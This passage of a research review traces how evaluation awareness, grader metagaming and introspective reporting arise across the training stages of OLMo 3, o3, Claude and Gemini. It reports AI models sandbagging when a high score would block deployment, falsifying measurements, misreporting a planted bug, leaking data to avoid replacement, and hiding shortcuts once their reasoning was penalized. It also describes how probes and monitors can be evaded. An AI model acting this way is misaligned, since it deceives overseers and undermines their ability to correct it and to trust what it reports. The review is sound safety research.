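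The rates depend heavily on the instructions to the rater. With a looser 0-to-100 scale, GPT-5.4 scored 57% to 67% of outputs from the post-trained OLMo checkpoints above zero, compared with 9% and 15% for the two base models. The researchers read 80 outputs from OLMo and Qwen models that only the looser scale had rated highly, and just four explicitly mentioned an evaluation. The others mostly discussed the assigned role or the instructions. A study that used only the looser scale would have reported a large jump at SFT.

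### Does the direction control what models say?

A MASK prompt that the probe scored as more test-like was hardly more likely to make the model mention a test. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the score for mentioning a test was at most 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them a random direction did at least as well. The correlations are low partly because such mentions are rare. If 6% of outputs show any sign of awareness, even a perfect predictor would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.41. All of the prompts were also tests, so there was less variation for the probe to detect.

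Heidari and colleagues changed what models wrote by steering their activations toward the "evaluator" side. The average rating on the 0-to-3 scale rose by up to 1.5 for Qwen3 8B, 0.7 for the final OLMo 3 7B and 0.2 for the final OLMo 3 32B. But the direction comes from sentences about evaluators, so it may only make the model more likely to write about evaluation, much as an injected "bread" vector makes it more likely to write "bread".

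The steering effect grew at every training stage in the 7B model but not at 32B, although the researchers summarize it as growing at every stage. At 32B, the effect was strongest in the base model, fell after SFT, stayed about the same after DPO and partly recovered in the final model. The steering results therefore don't support a general claim that post-training increases the direction's influence on what a model writes.

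### Is the probe detecting a test or a style of text?

The two groups of prompts differ in topic, style and length as well as in whether they are tests. MASK prompts often give the model a role, such as a company spokesperson speaking to a reporter, which few real users do. A direction that separates the groups could reflect these differences rather than whether a prompt is a test.

Heidari and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the 16 pairs they used to build the direction match in style and content. This matching makes it more likely that the direction is related to evaluators. But it doesn't explain why MASK prompts score differently from user messages, since a direction built from matched pairs can still respond to other features of new text.

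In Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, averaging the scores over all tokens gave an AUC of about 0.3 in the middle and later layers, so MASK prompts scored as less test-like than user messages. A threshold set on math and trivia benchmarks also gave below-chance accuracy on MASK. These results make this concern more serious, because a direction that represented "this is a test" should have put all the benchmarks on the same side.

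Other studies disagree about what drives test recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that recognition increases with model size in four model families. Heidari and colleagues cite a study of 37 open models by Nayan and colleagues, which found that recognition depended on instruction tuning rather than size. In that study, models largely recognized the format of benchmarks. The findings are compatible if larger models represent more about a text but need instruction tuning to use that information when asked.

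A better test would vary purpose and style separately. Researchers could rewrite benchmark questions as casual requests and real requests as benchmark questions, then run both through every OLMo checkpoint. If the probe classified the rewritten prompts by their new style, SFT would have improved the model's ability to recognize format rather than its awareness of tests.

### How SFT can teach a model to talk about tests

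Much of OLMo 3's reasoning about whether it is being tested probably comes from its SFT examples. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave checkpoints of the 32B model 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks, mostly harmful requests and attempted jailbreaks. A judge model checked the responses for reasoning about whether the situation was a test.

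At the last pretraining checkpoint evaluated, only about 1.2% of completed reasoning traces showed awareness of being tested or graded. The rate was roughly 15% in the released base model, which was the starting point for comparing later stages. That model had also been through mid-training and training on long texts, and the long texts seem to account for most of the increase. So not all of the growth before the DPO checkpoint came from SFT.

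The rate was high throughout SFT, fell sharply at DPO and rose again during RL. To find out why, Bharadwaj and Kirk examined 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data:

| Answers in the training data | Model that wrote them | Share that mention a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | DeepSeek-R1 | 21% |
| Preferred answers for DPO | Qwen3 32B | 8% |
| Rejected answers for DPO | Qwen3 0.6B | 1.6% |

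SFT trains the model to imitate answers that often mention testing, so we would expect a higher rate of such remarks. The model can learn which kinds of request precede them without getting better at recognizing tests. The evidence is indirect because these datasets belong to the 7B model's recipe, while the checkpoints were 32B.

The fall at DPO is harder to explain, because the preference pairs favor mentioning tests. If the answers in each pair are independent, only the preferred one mentions a test in $0.08\times0.984=7.9\%$ of pairs, and only the rejected one does in $0.92\times0.016=1.5\%$. Based on this feature alone, DPO should have made such remarks more common. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned to mention tests less because most preferred answers don't mention them, but the DPO loss depends on how the preferred answer differs from the rejected one.

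DPO may instead have discouraged some other feature that tends to accompany these remarks, or the pairs outside this safety subset may have outweighed those in it. The drop also depends on the prompts. On MASK, Heidari and colleagues found a smaller drop at the DPO stage in the 7B model and none in the 32B model.

The evidence that RL raises the rate is stronger. The rate rose about 1.5-fold on average during the RL run, and 2- to 2.5-fold on Fortress, the most realistic of the five benchmarks. Bharadwaj and Kirk also cite an earlier comparison of OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1, which used the same data at every stage but differ by about three weeks of RL. The extra RL roughly doubled the rate. The comparison is close to a controlled experiment, although it doesn't show which RL tasks were responsible.

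### What changed in o3 during RL

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a study on OpenAI's alignment research blog, followed o3 through part of its RL on capability tasks, before any safety or alignment training. The share of samples whose written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests.

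A broader category, which they call metagaming, increased on both kinds of test. Metagaming is reasoning about grading, reward or oversight outside the task's scenario. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will catch a shortcut in its code is metagaming, even if it takes no position on whether it is in training, a test or real use. The model can also be wrong about what the grader rewards.

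The model also rarely used the words "reward", "watchers" or "scoreboard" early in this stretch of RL, but later used them more often, and increasingly to refer to something outside the story. Its behavior changed as well, as it searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed was there.

A model that writes more has more chances to mention a grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked for this effect in a test where the model records measurements above a permitted limit and could falsify them. Metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't explain the increase in this test.

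Another test had two versions, and both told the model it was being evaluated. In the standard version, a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment, which gave it a reason to sandbag, or do badly on purpose. In the counterfactual version, a score *below* the threshold would block deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the standard version.

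This result is especially useful because the model didn't have to work out in either version that it was being tested. During RL, the change was in how often it reasoned about being tested when the incentives made that relevant. The standard version may also look more like a well-known kind of safety test, which could prompt more discussion of testing.

Another finding supports the same interpretation. When the researchers asked the model whether transcripts came from tests or real use, its accuracy did not improve significantly over this period. They suggest that RL may have changed the model's tendency to mention testing rather than its ability to recognize it. In signal detection theory terms, this resembles a change in criterion more than a change in sensitivity.

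The later training that turned this checkpoint into the deployed o3 had very different effects from one test to another:

| Test | Metagaming, late RL → deployed | Misaligned actions, late RL → deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly on an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Answer questions when a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Record measurements above a permitted limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

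The last row could mean that the model learned to be honest for its own sake, or that it still considers the grader but no longer writes about it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell these explanations apart. Stated awareness is therefore a less reliable measure after safety training than before.

### Comparing snapshots in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a measurement, taken during training, of how often the model represented being graded while it worked on coding tasks. Anthropic ran this analysis on another version of the model and warns that the final version may have developed differently.

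The researchers mainly used a natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into a short description. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each transcript, and a Claude model judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. Because these descriptions can be wrong, the researchers compared them with directions built from pairs of prompts, such as one about writing code and one about writing code "in a training episode". Transcripts that the autoencoder method flagged generally scored higher on these directions.

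Awareness of a grader rose across successive snapshots of the model, mainly in tasks where Anthropic saw a high risk that the model could exploit an AI grader. Most of the increase was in passive awareness that a grader existed, with a smaller increase in reasoning about how to satisfy it. The model almost never mentioned the grader or how to satisfy it in its text. A monitor that read only the written reasoning also found an increase, but flagged far fewer transcripts.

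Rewards could have encouraged grader awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the grader directions in the high-risk tasks, the model earned less reward and showed certain habits of presentation less often. Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real use inside the company, so the model seems to respond to features of the training tasks rather than expect a grader everywhere.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a different pattern for awareness that the model states openly. A majority of long coding episodes already mentioned a grader at the start of RL, and the rate stayed roughly constant. The raters didn't count episodes whose prompt had mentioned a grader. Anthropic analyzed long and short episodes separately because long ones mentioned graders much more often, so a change in length could have been mistaken for a change in awareness. At the end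 of training, the rate was about 5% in tasks on alignment and on being helpful, honest and harmless.

If the habit was there when RL began, RL on this model can't have created it. The card doesn't identify the source, but it says the training data included text generated by other models. OLMo 3, for example, learned to mention tests through SFT on answers from R1, which DeepSeek had trained with large amounts of RL. A habit that RL produced in one model may therefore appear in another before that model's own RL begins.

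Figures for other models are less informative about when awareness arises. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research quotes Anthropic as reporting that stated awareness increased over the training of Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which the model also acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test result. According to Forkast, a news site, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. That figure is for the finished model, so it can't show which training stage was responsible.

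### Why the SFT and RL findings don't conflict

It would be easy to read these studies as disagreeing about whether test awareness comes from SFT or RL. But they measure different things, from different starting points:

| Model and period | Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B, base to SFT | Any sign of awareness in answers to MASK | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| OLMo 3 32B, DPO to final | Any sign of awareness in answers to MASK | 3.8% | 6.1% |
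| o3, part of capability RL | Stated awareness on alignment tests | 2% | 20.6% |
| A version of Claude Mythos 5, across snapshots | Mostly unspoken awareness of a grader in high-risk coding tasks | Lower | Higher |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, during RL | Stated awareness of a grader in long coding episodes | Over half | About the same |

The evidence that this awareness comes from SFT is largely a direction that separates two kinds of prompt, while the evidence for RL is how often a model writes about tests or graders. Both findings can hold for the same model. In OLMo 3 32B, the direction hardly changed between the DPO and final checkpoints, while signs of awareness in the model's answers became more common.

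Even so, RL may do more than make models talk about what they already represent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tried steering o3 with the same kind of "evaluation" and "deployment" pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. The results were mixed, and in some tests steering in either direction removed misaligned actions. They concluded that the difference between evaluation and deployment was probably the wrong concept for o3, which seemed to respond more to what was being rewarded or monitored. If RL builds a representation of graders, a probe for tests could miss it. The increase in Claude's unspoken grader awareness suggests that RL may build such a representation.

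Measures of test awareness can disagree even within one model. Anthropic compared activation probes, the autoencoder's descriptions and Claude's own ratings of how likely a conversation was to be a test. All three tended to be higher for more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly with one another. They may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be poor measures.

Researchers could compare OLMo 3's checkpoints directly by giving each one the same coding tasks, some with a hidden grader and some from real use, and measuring separate directions for "test" and "grader". They could also ask the model which tasks it thinks someone will grade, and count how often it mentions grading unprompted. If RL increased only the unprompted remarks, it would have changed the model's willingness to mention graders. If the grader direction and the answers to direct questions also improved,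 RL would have taught the model to recognize graders.

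## At which stage can these capacities be strengthened, weakened or monitored?

Developers can change a self-modeling capacity at a different stage from the one where it arose. OLMo 3.1 first reported injected concepts reliably after preference training, but brief supervised training has taught other models to report them far more often. Models form expectations about AI throughout pretraining, but developers can change those expectations almost as well by adding new text about AI only at the very end. Removing a capacity is harder, because later training can stop a model from mentioning something it still represents.

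### Adding and removing text about AI

In the alignment pretraining experiments described earlier, filtering out most text about AI made base models less likely to choose misaligned actions when told to act as an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues also generated about 11 billion tokens of invented news articles, research papers and stories in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. They added versions in which the AI chose well to one model's training text and versions in which it chose badly to another's. These documents made up about 1% of each model's training text.

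| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, questions the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to questions that no document had covered. However, all the questions were choices between two actions, and the same model wrote them from texts about AI safety.

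The effect of the pretraining text persisted after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same SFT and DPO, then tested them with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior. The model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also chose it less often than the ordinary-text model, so post-training doesn't simply preserve the base models' ranking.

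The timing of the good examples made little difference. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% when the examples had been present throughout base-model training, and 15.2% when they appeared only in the last 1%, with about a tenth as many invented documents. A developer could therefore try this on an existing base model without repeating pretraining. Average scores across seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. These results come from one training run per condition, without RL.

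OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found much weaker effects in a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained copies on 340 million tokens of the same good or bad documents, then gave them SFT and RL on reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On the original two-choice questions, the copies still differed in the expected direction, but by less. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as one trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, all three copies had about the same average score.

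This may be because documents of either kind make alignment a more prominent topic for the model. OpenAI also suggests that the documents might make the model better at noticing tests. If so, an intervention meant to improve an assistant's character would have strengthened its situational awareness instead, and researchers could mistake that for better character.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model on documents about how it should behave and why can determine what it learns from later supervised fine-tuning. In a simple demonstration, the researchers trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on different explanations for the same taste in cheese. One set of documents attributed it to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a preference for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations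 about cheese. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

A second experiment examined how a model treats its own continued existence. The documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and drew partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. In the test, an agent handling a company's email finds out that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this through harmful actions such as leaking data. Training on the documents and then on example conversations reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B.

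Those two models were already assistants when they were trained on the documents, so the result doesn't show that such training has to come before post-training. The documents also weren't always necessary. Training on example conversations with written reasoning, without the documents, left harmful actions at 48% in Qwen2.5 but reduced them to 14% in Qwen3. With enough of those examples, Qwen3's rate fell to almost zero with or without the documents. The documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed, by a factor of about 10 to 60 depending on the model and the type of example.

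Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as RL. The team warns against assuming the same for other model families. Changing the SFT data may be a better first step than redesigning RL, at least for Gemini.

### What filtering can't remove, and how adding text could backfire

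Filtering training data is best suited to removing factual knowledge. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers might remove detailed discussions of how they monitor models' reasoning, since these could help a model infer when it is being monitored. But a model that had never read about monitoring could still learn to recognize the style of a benchmark question.

Filtering the training text cannot remove information that comes from the network's design, such as the location of a disturbed sentence, which a probe could find even in an untrained network. Developers could only influence whether the model learns to use that information in its answers.

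Adding text raises a different concern. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online post, argues that a capable model could recognize that the added documents are fabricated, partly because nothing else in its training text refers to them. The assistant might then take on a familiar character from fiction, the child who rebels after discovering that its parents lied about the world, and become distrustful when the training was meant to make it cooperative.

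Readers objected that there is no direct evidence of such a reaction, and that developers could avoid the deception by telling the model that the documents are synthetic. They added that, to react this way, a model would need to be aware of its situation while reading the documents or remember them in detail later. One reader cited a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, which found that a source's apparent reliability hardly affected whether fine-tuning on its documents implanted a belief. The post's author replied that the same study found beliefs contradicting basic facts about the world to be brittle, and that alignment pretraining uses hundreds of times more synthetic text.

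The objection about timing is fairly convincing for pretraining, because base models rarely speak as an AI, but less so for later stages, when an assistant could reason about how its developers trained it. Labeling the documents would be an easy way to address the concern, though someone would need to check that labeled documents work as well as unlabeled ones.

### Training a model to report injected thoughts

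Training aimed directly at self-report can have a large effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* trained a bias vector, which is a fixed vector added to the model's activations on every input, for the Gemma 3 27B assistant. The training set had 8,000 examples, half with one of 400 concepts injected and half with nothing injected. The target answer named the concept if there was one and otherwise said that there was no injected thought.

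On 100 concepts left out of training, the best vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points, with no false alarms. It helped even when the concept was injected at a later layer than the vector, and the layers where injections were easiest to detect stayed much the same. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly amplified an existing ability and made the model more assertive in reporting.

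This fits the idea that the assistant was sensitive to many injections but its threshold for reporting them was too high. If a model's evidence separates injected trials from controls by a wide margin, lowering the threshold will add many hits and hardly any false alarms. The vector also suppressed the main gate feature.

Weakening refusals had a similar effect but also produced more false alarms. When Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Gemma, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The new rates correspond to a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1.8. With the usual correction for zero false alarms, the original $d'$ would be about 1.4 if there were 100 control trials, or 2.1 if there were 1,000. The whole improvement could therefore come from a greater willingness to report an injection, with no gain in sensitivity.

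Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, fine-tuned a smaller model, DeepSeek-7B, to report injected concepts, and it went from almost no ability to frequent success. Before training, the model usually answered that an AI language model cannot detect thoughts. It correctly reported an injected concept in 1 of 240 trials and made false reports in 4 of 60 controls. Fonseca Rivera trained small adapters on 40 concepts, injecting each at only the last token of the prompt, so the model had to carry the information forward as it wrote its answer.

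Afterwards, it detected and named 17 of 20 new concepts (85%) at the weakest injection strength tested, with no false reports in 60 controls. At the strongest setting, it detected 95% of injections but named only 55% correctly, partly because it began repeating itself.

In the OLMo comparison, imitating ordinary preferred answers did not teach a model to detect injections, but DPO did. Supervised training succeeded in the experiments above because the correct answer depended on whether an injection had taken place. The behavior that training rewards may therefore matter more than whether the training takes place at the SFT or DPO stage.

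### Does this training generalize?

Both methods generalize to new concepts, but only in a limited way, because the kind of disturbance was the same and the question was much the same. The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems. Control trials contain no concept, so assigning them to new concepts doesn't make them harder, and repeating them mostly tests the model's default answer to a familiar prompt.

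Fonseca Rivera injected vectors at the same layer in training and testing. He did not test whether the model could distinguish injected thoughts from text, notice words that someone else had put in its reply, or control its internal states. The model may have learned to translate one layer's activations into words. That is a real connection between an internal state and an answer, but it could be useless for reporting a hidden goal or an uncertain belief, because neither involves a researcher adding a vector.

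Training could also teach a model to base its answers on a signal that is misleading in other settings, as with OLMo 2's authorship judgments. For example, a model trained to report artificial injections might learn to respond to unusually large activations, and then mistake an ordinary but surprising input for an injected thought.

More useful tests would use states that arise without an injection. For example, researchers could have a model silently choose a word, confirm the choice from its activations, and ask what it chose. They could also ask how confident it is in its answers and compare that with its accuracy. If training on injections improved both kinds of report without training on either, it would have taught the model something broader than decoding concept vectors.

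Training that strengthens these capacities may also weaken refusals. Macar and colleagues discuss a 2026 study by Rivera and Africa, whose fine-tuned model detected steering with up to 95.5% accuracy on new concepts but became worse at refusing requests. Removing Gemma's refusal direction also increased detection, so training a model to be open about its internal states may partly conflict with training it to refuse. Developers would need to retest refusals after any training for such openness.

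### Training on reflections the model never has to write

A model's behavior can also change when it learns what it would say about that behavior. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls this counterfactual reflection training. It tests the idea that a model's silent reasoning uses representations of things it might say, so that changing what it would say if asked should also change what it does when nobody asks. The researchers applied it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a finished assistant:

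1. Start 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's RL training and cut each off at a random turn.
2. Add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Give the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution and have it write a reflection on the task. Then delete the principles from the example.
4. Fine-tune the model on these reflections, computing the loss only on the reflection itself.

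The tests never asked the model to reflect. In the first, an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one in the code. The model had to write a short progress report, and a grader scored the report's dishonesty from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). In the second test, the instructions gave the model a professional role with a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to increase fees.

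After training, J-lens readouts on the test prompts contained more words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth". The researchers removed the directions for these and related words from both versions of the model:

| Model | Dishonesty about the planted bug | Deception in a professional role |
|---|---|---|
| Before reflection training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
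| Before, with the directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After, with the directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the directions reduced the difference between the two versions from 0.18 to 0.03, so the implanted representations account for most of the improvement. On the second test, the difference fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. Removing the directions also made the original model more deceptive, so most of the improvement on the second test must have another cause.

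The base model largely lacks the assistant's reactions to its own conduct, but developers can evidently still reshape these reactions after post-training with a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This makes monitoring less reliable, because once developers have trained words such as "honest" into the readout, finding those words in a new situation is weaker evidence that the model will behave honestly there.

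### Why less talk does not mean less awareness

If developers penalize a model for mentioning tests or graders, it may simply stop mentioning them. Google described a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well without doing the task properly) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training with a penalty that had access to the model's reasoning, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts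 stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

The model's reasoning became a misleading record of its shortcuts. Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and took 11 silently. By the end it would have taken 126, mentioning about 80 and taking 46 silently. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a 10% drop, while silent ones quadrupled. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

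Taking shortcuts is not a self-modeling capacity, but the same problem arises with metagaming. In their study for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against a model's written reasoning, or against a probe, may make the model better at avoiding detection. So when metagaming nearly disappeared from one of o3's tests after safety training, the model may have been metagaming less or only hiding it better. A model could also pass alignment training by revising its guess about what the grader rewards, which may be easier to learn than caring about the user.

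Recognizing a test can make a model misbehave less during it, so good behavior in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. Making a model mention tests less often would not solve this if the model still recognized them. It would also remove a warning to developers that the test result might be unreliable.

Developers could also reduce remarks about tests by changing the SFT data. OLMo 3 probably learned some of these remarks by imitating another model's answers, which developers could rewrite or leave out. This would avoid using a penalty, which could teach the model to hide that it recognizes a test. But OLMo 3's base model could already distinguish benchmark prompts from ordinary requests, and changing the SFT data would not remove that ability.

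The reward itself may be the best place to intervene on habits that grow during RL. If a model gets more reward by working out how a grader behaves, making the grader harder to exploit removes that incentive, whereas penalizing the model's written reasoning leaves it in place. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for finding such causes by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

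### Which monitors carry over from the base model?

No study seems to have tested probe transfer for self-modeling as a whole, but the comparisons in earlier sections suggest different answers for different signals:

| Signal | What happens after the base model | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement | The direction hardly changes | Reuse the probe and recheck its threshold |
| Character traits | Base-model vectors usually still steer the assistant | Try the vector, but test it as a detector first |
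| Test or ordinary use | The direction changes at SFT and then hardly at all | Fit a new probe after SFT |
| Refusal | The base model's direction worked poorly in the Llama 3.1 assistant | Fit the probe on the assistant |
| Injected thoughts | The gate features are weak in the base model | Look for them in the assistant |
| Presence of a grader | Awareness can grow during RL | Retest throughout RL |

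The cosine between the old and new directions gives a rough idea of how much a probe will lose. Suppose two kinds of input differ only along the new direction, and all other variation is equally large in every direction. A probe along the old direction, with cosine $\rho$ to the new one, then has sensitivity

$$d'_{\text{old}}=\rho\,d'_{\text{new}}$$

In OLMo 3 7B, the direction that represents being tested had a cosine of 0.72 between the base model and later checkpoints. If a probe trained on a later checkpoint had a $d'$ of 2 there, the base model's probe would have a $d'$ of 1.44, and its AUC would be 0.85 instead of 0.92. A probe trained on the SFT checkpoint would lose almost no accuracy on the final one. These estimates assume that activations vary equally in all directions, but real activations vary much more in some than in others, so the actual loss could be larger or smaller.

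A probe's threshold can fail even when its direction still works. If a monitor gives false alarms on 1% of ordinary inputs and training then raises every score by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate becomes 9%. The AUC would stay the same, so a developer who checked only the AUC would miss the problem. The developer can fix it by resetting the threshold using the new checkpoint's scores on ordinary inputs.

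Probe transfer also depends on token position. Laubrock's probes transferred much better at the words of a text than at the last position of the prompt, and base models have little experience with the chat template's tokens. It therefore makes sense to reuse probes that read the content of a message and refit those that read the start of the assistant's reply.

Developers could run both the old probe and a newly fitted one on the same labeled examples at every checkpoint. They would occasionally need to add examples from new situations, because a signal might acquire a new meaning. Lists of suspicious words need updating for the same reason. Across five tests, o3 used the name "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", apparently as a loose label for anything related to AI safety or evaluation. A keyword search would either miss these remarks or count them as references to Redwood Research, a real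 organization.

Monitors also need protection from training. If developers reward a model for scoring low on a probe, a low score is no longer reliable evidence that the underlying representation is gone. At least one probe should play no part in training, though this isn't a complete safeguard, because a change that defeats one probe may defeat similar ones. While models' written reasoning is still readable, Schoen and Nitishinskaya are using it to check other detection methods.

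### Benefits and risks of more self-aware models

Macar and colleagues point out that if a model's self-reports were reliable, researchers might learn about its beliefs, goals and uncertainties without having to reverse-engineer its mechanisms. Such reports could also reveal something researchers had not thought to look for, which a probe for a chosen property cannot do. Even a modest ability to recognize missing knowledge is useful, because it can lead a model to answer "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer.

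The main danger is that a model could use the same knowledge against its overseers. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, greater situational awareness could let future models pretend to be aligned during training or get around oversight once deployed. In their example, a model working with sensitive data concludes that nobody is likely to log its actions, so it behaves worse. Training models to notice steering could also make some safety tests less reliable, because researchers use steering to study how models behave when they don't suspect interference.

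Evidence of such awareness in ordinary use is still limited. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled assistant turns in ChatGPT traffic. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use. But these counts cover only what the models wrote, and Google's accident is a reason not to treat them as upper limits.

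A less obvious risk of more detailed self-reports is that people would trust them too much. A model trained to say "I detect an injected thought about volcanoes" sounds as if it can inspect itself in general, although its developers may have tested only one kind of injection. The risk is greatest for reports about goals, because there is usually no independent record to check them against.

These benefits and risks depend on different capacities. Recognizing what it doesn't know is the safest capacity to strengthen in a model now, because developers can check it against correct answers and it can improve without the model getting better at recognizing tests. Training on internal states is worth pursuing in research models, where the states are known and mistakes do little harm. Developers have much less reason to reward a model for working out when it is being tested or how its grader works,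 because it needs neither to do a user's task well.
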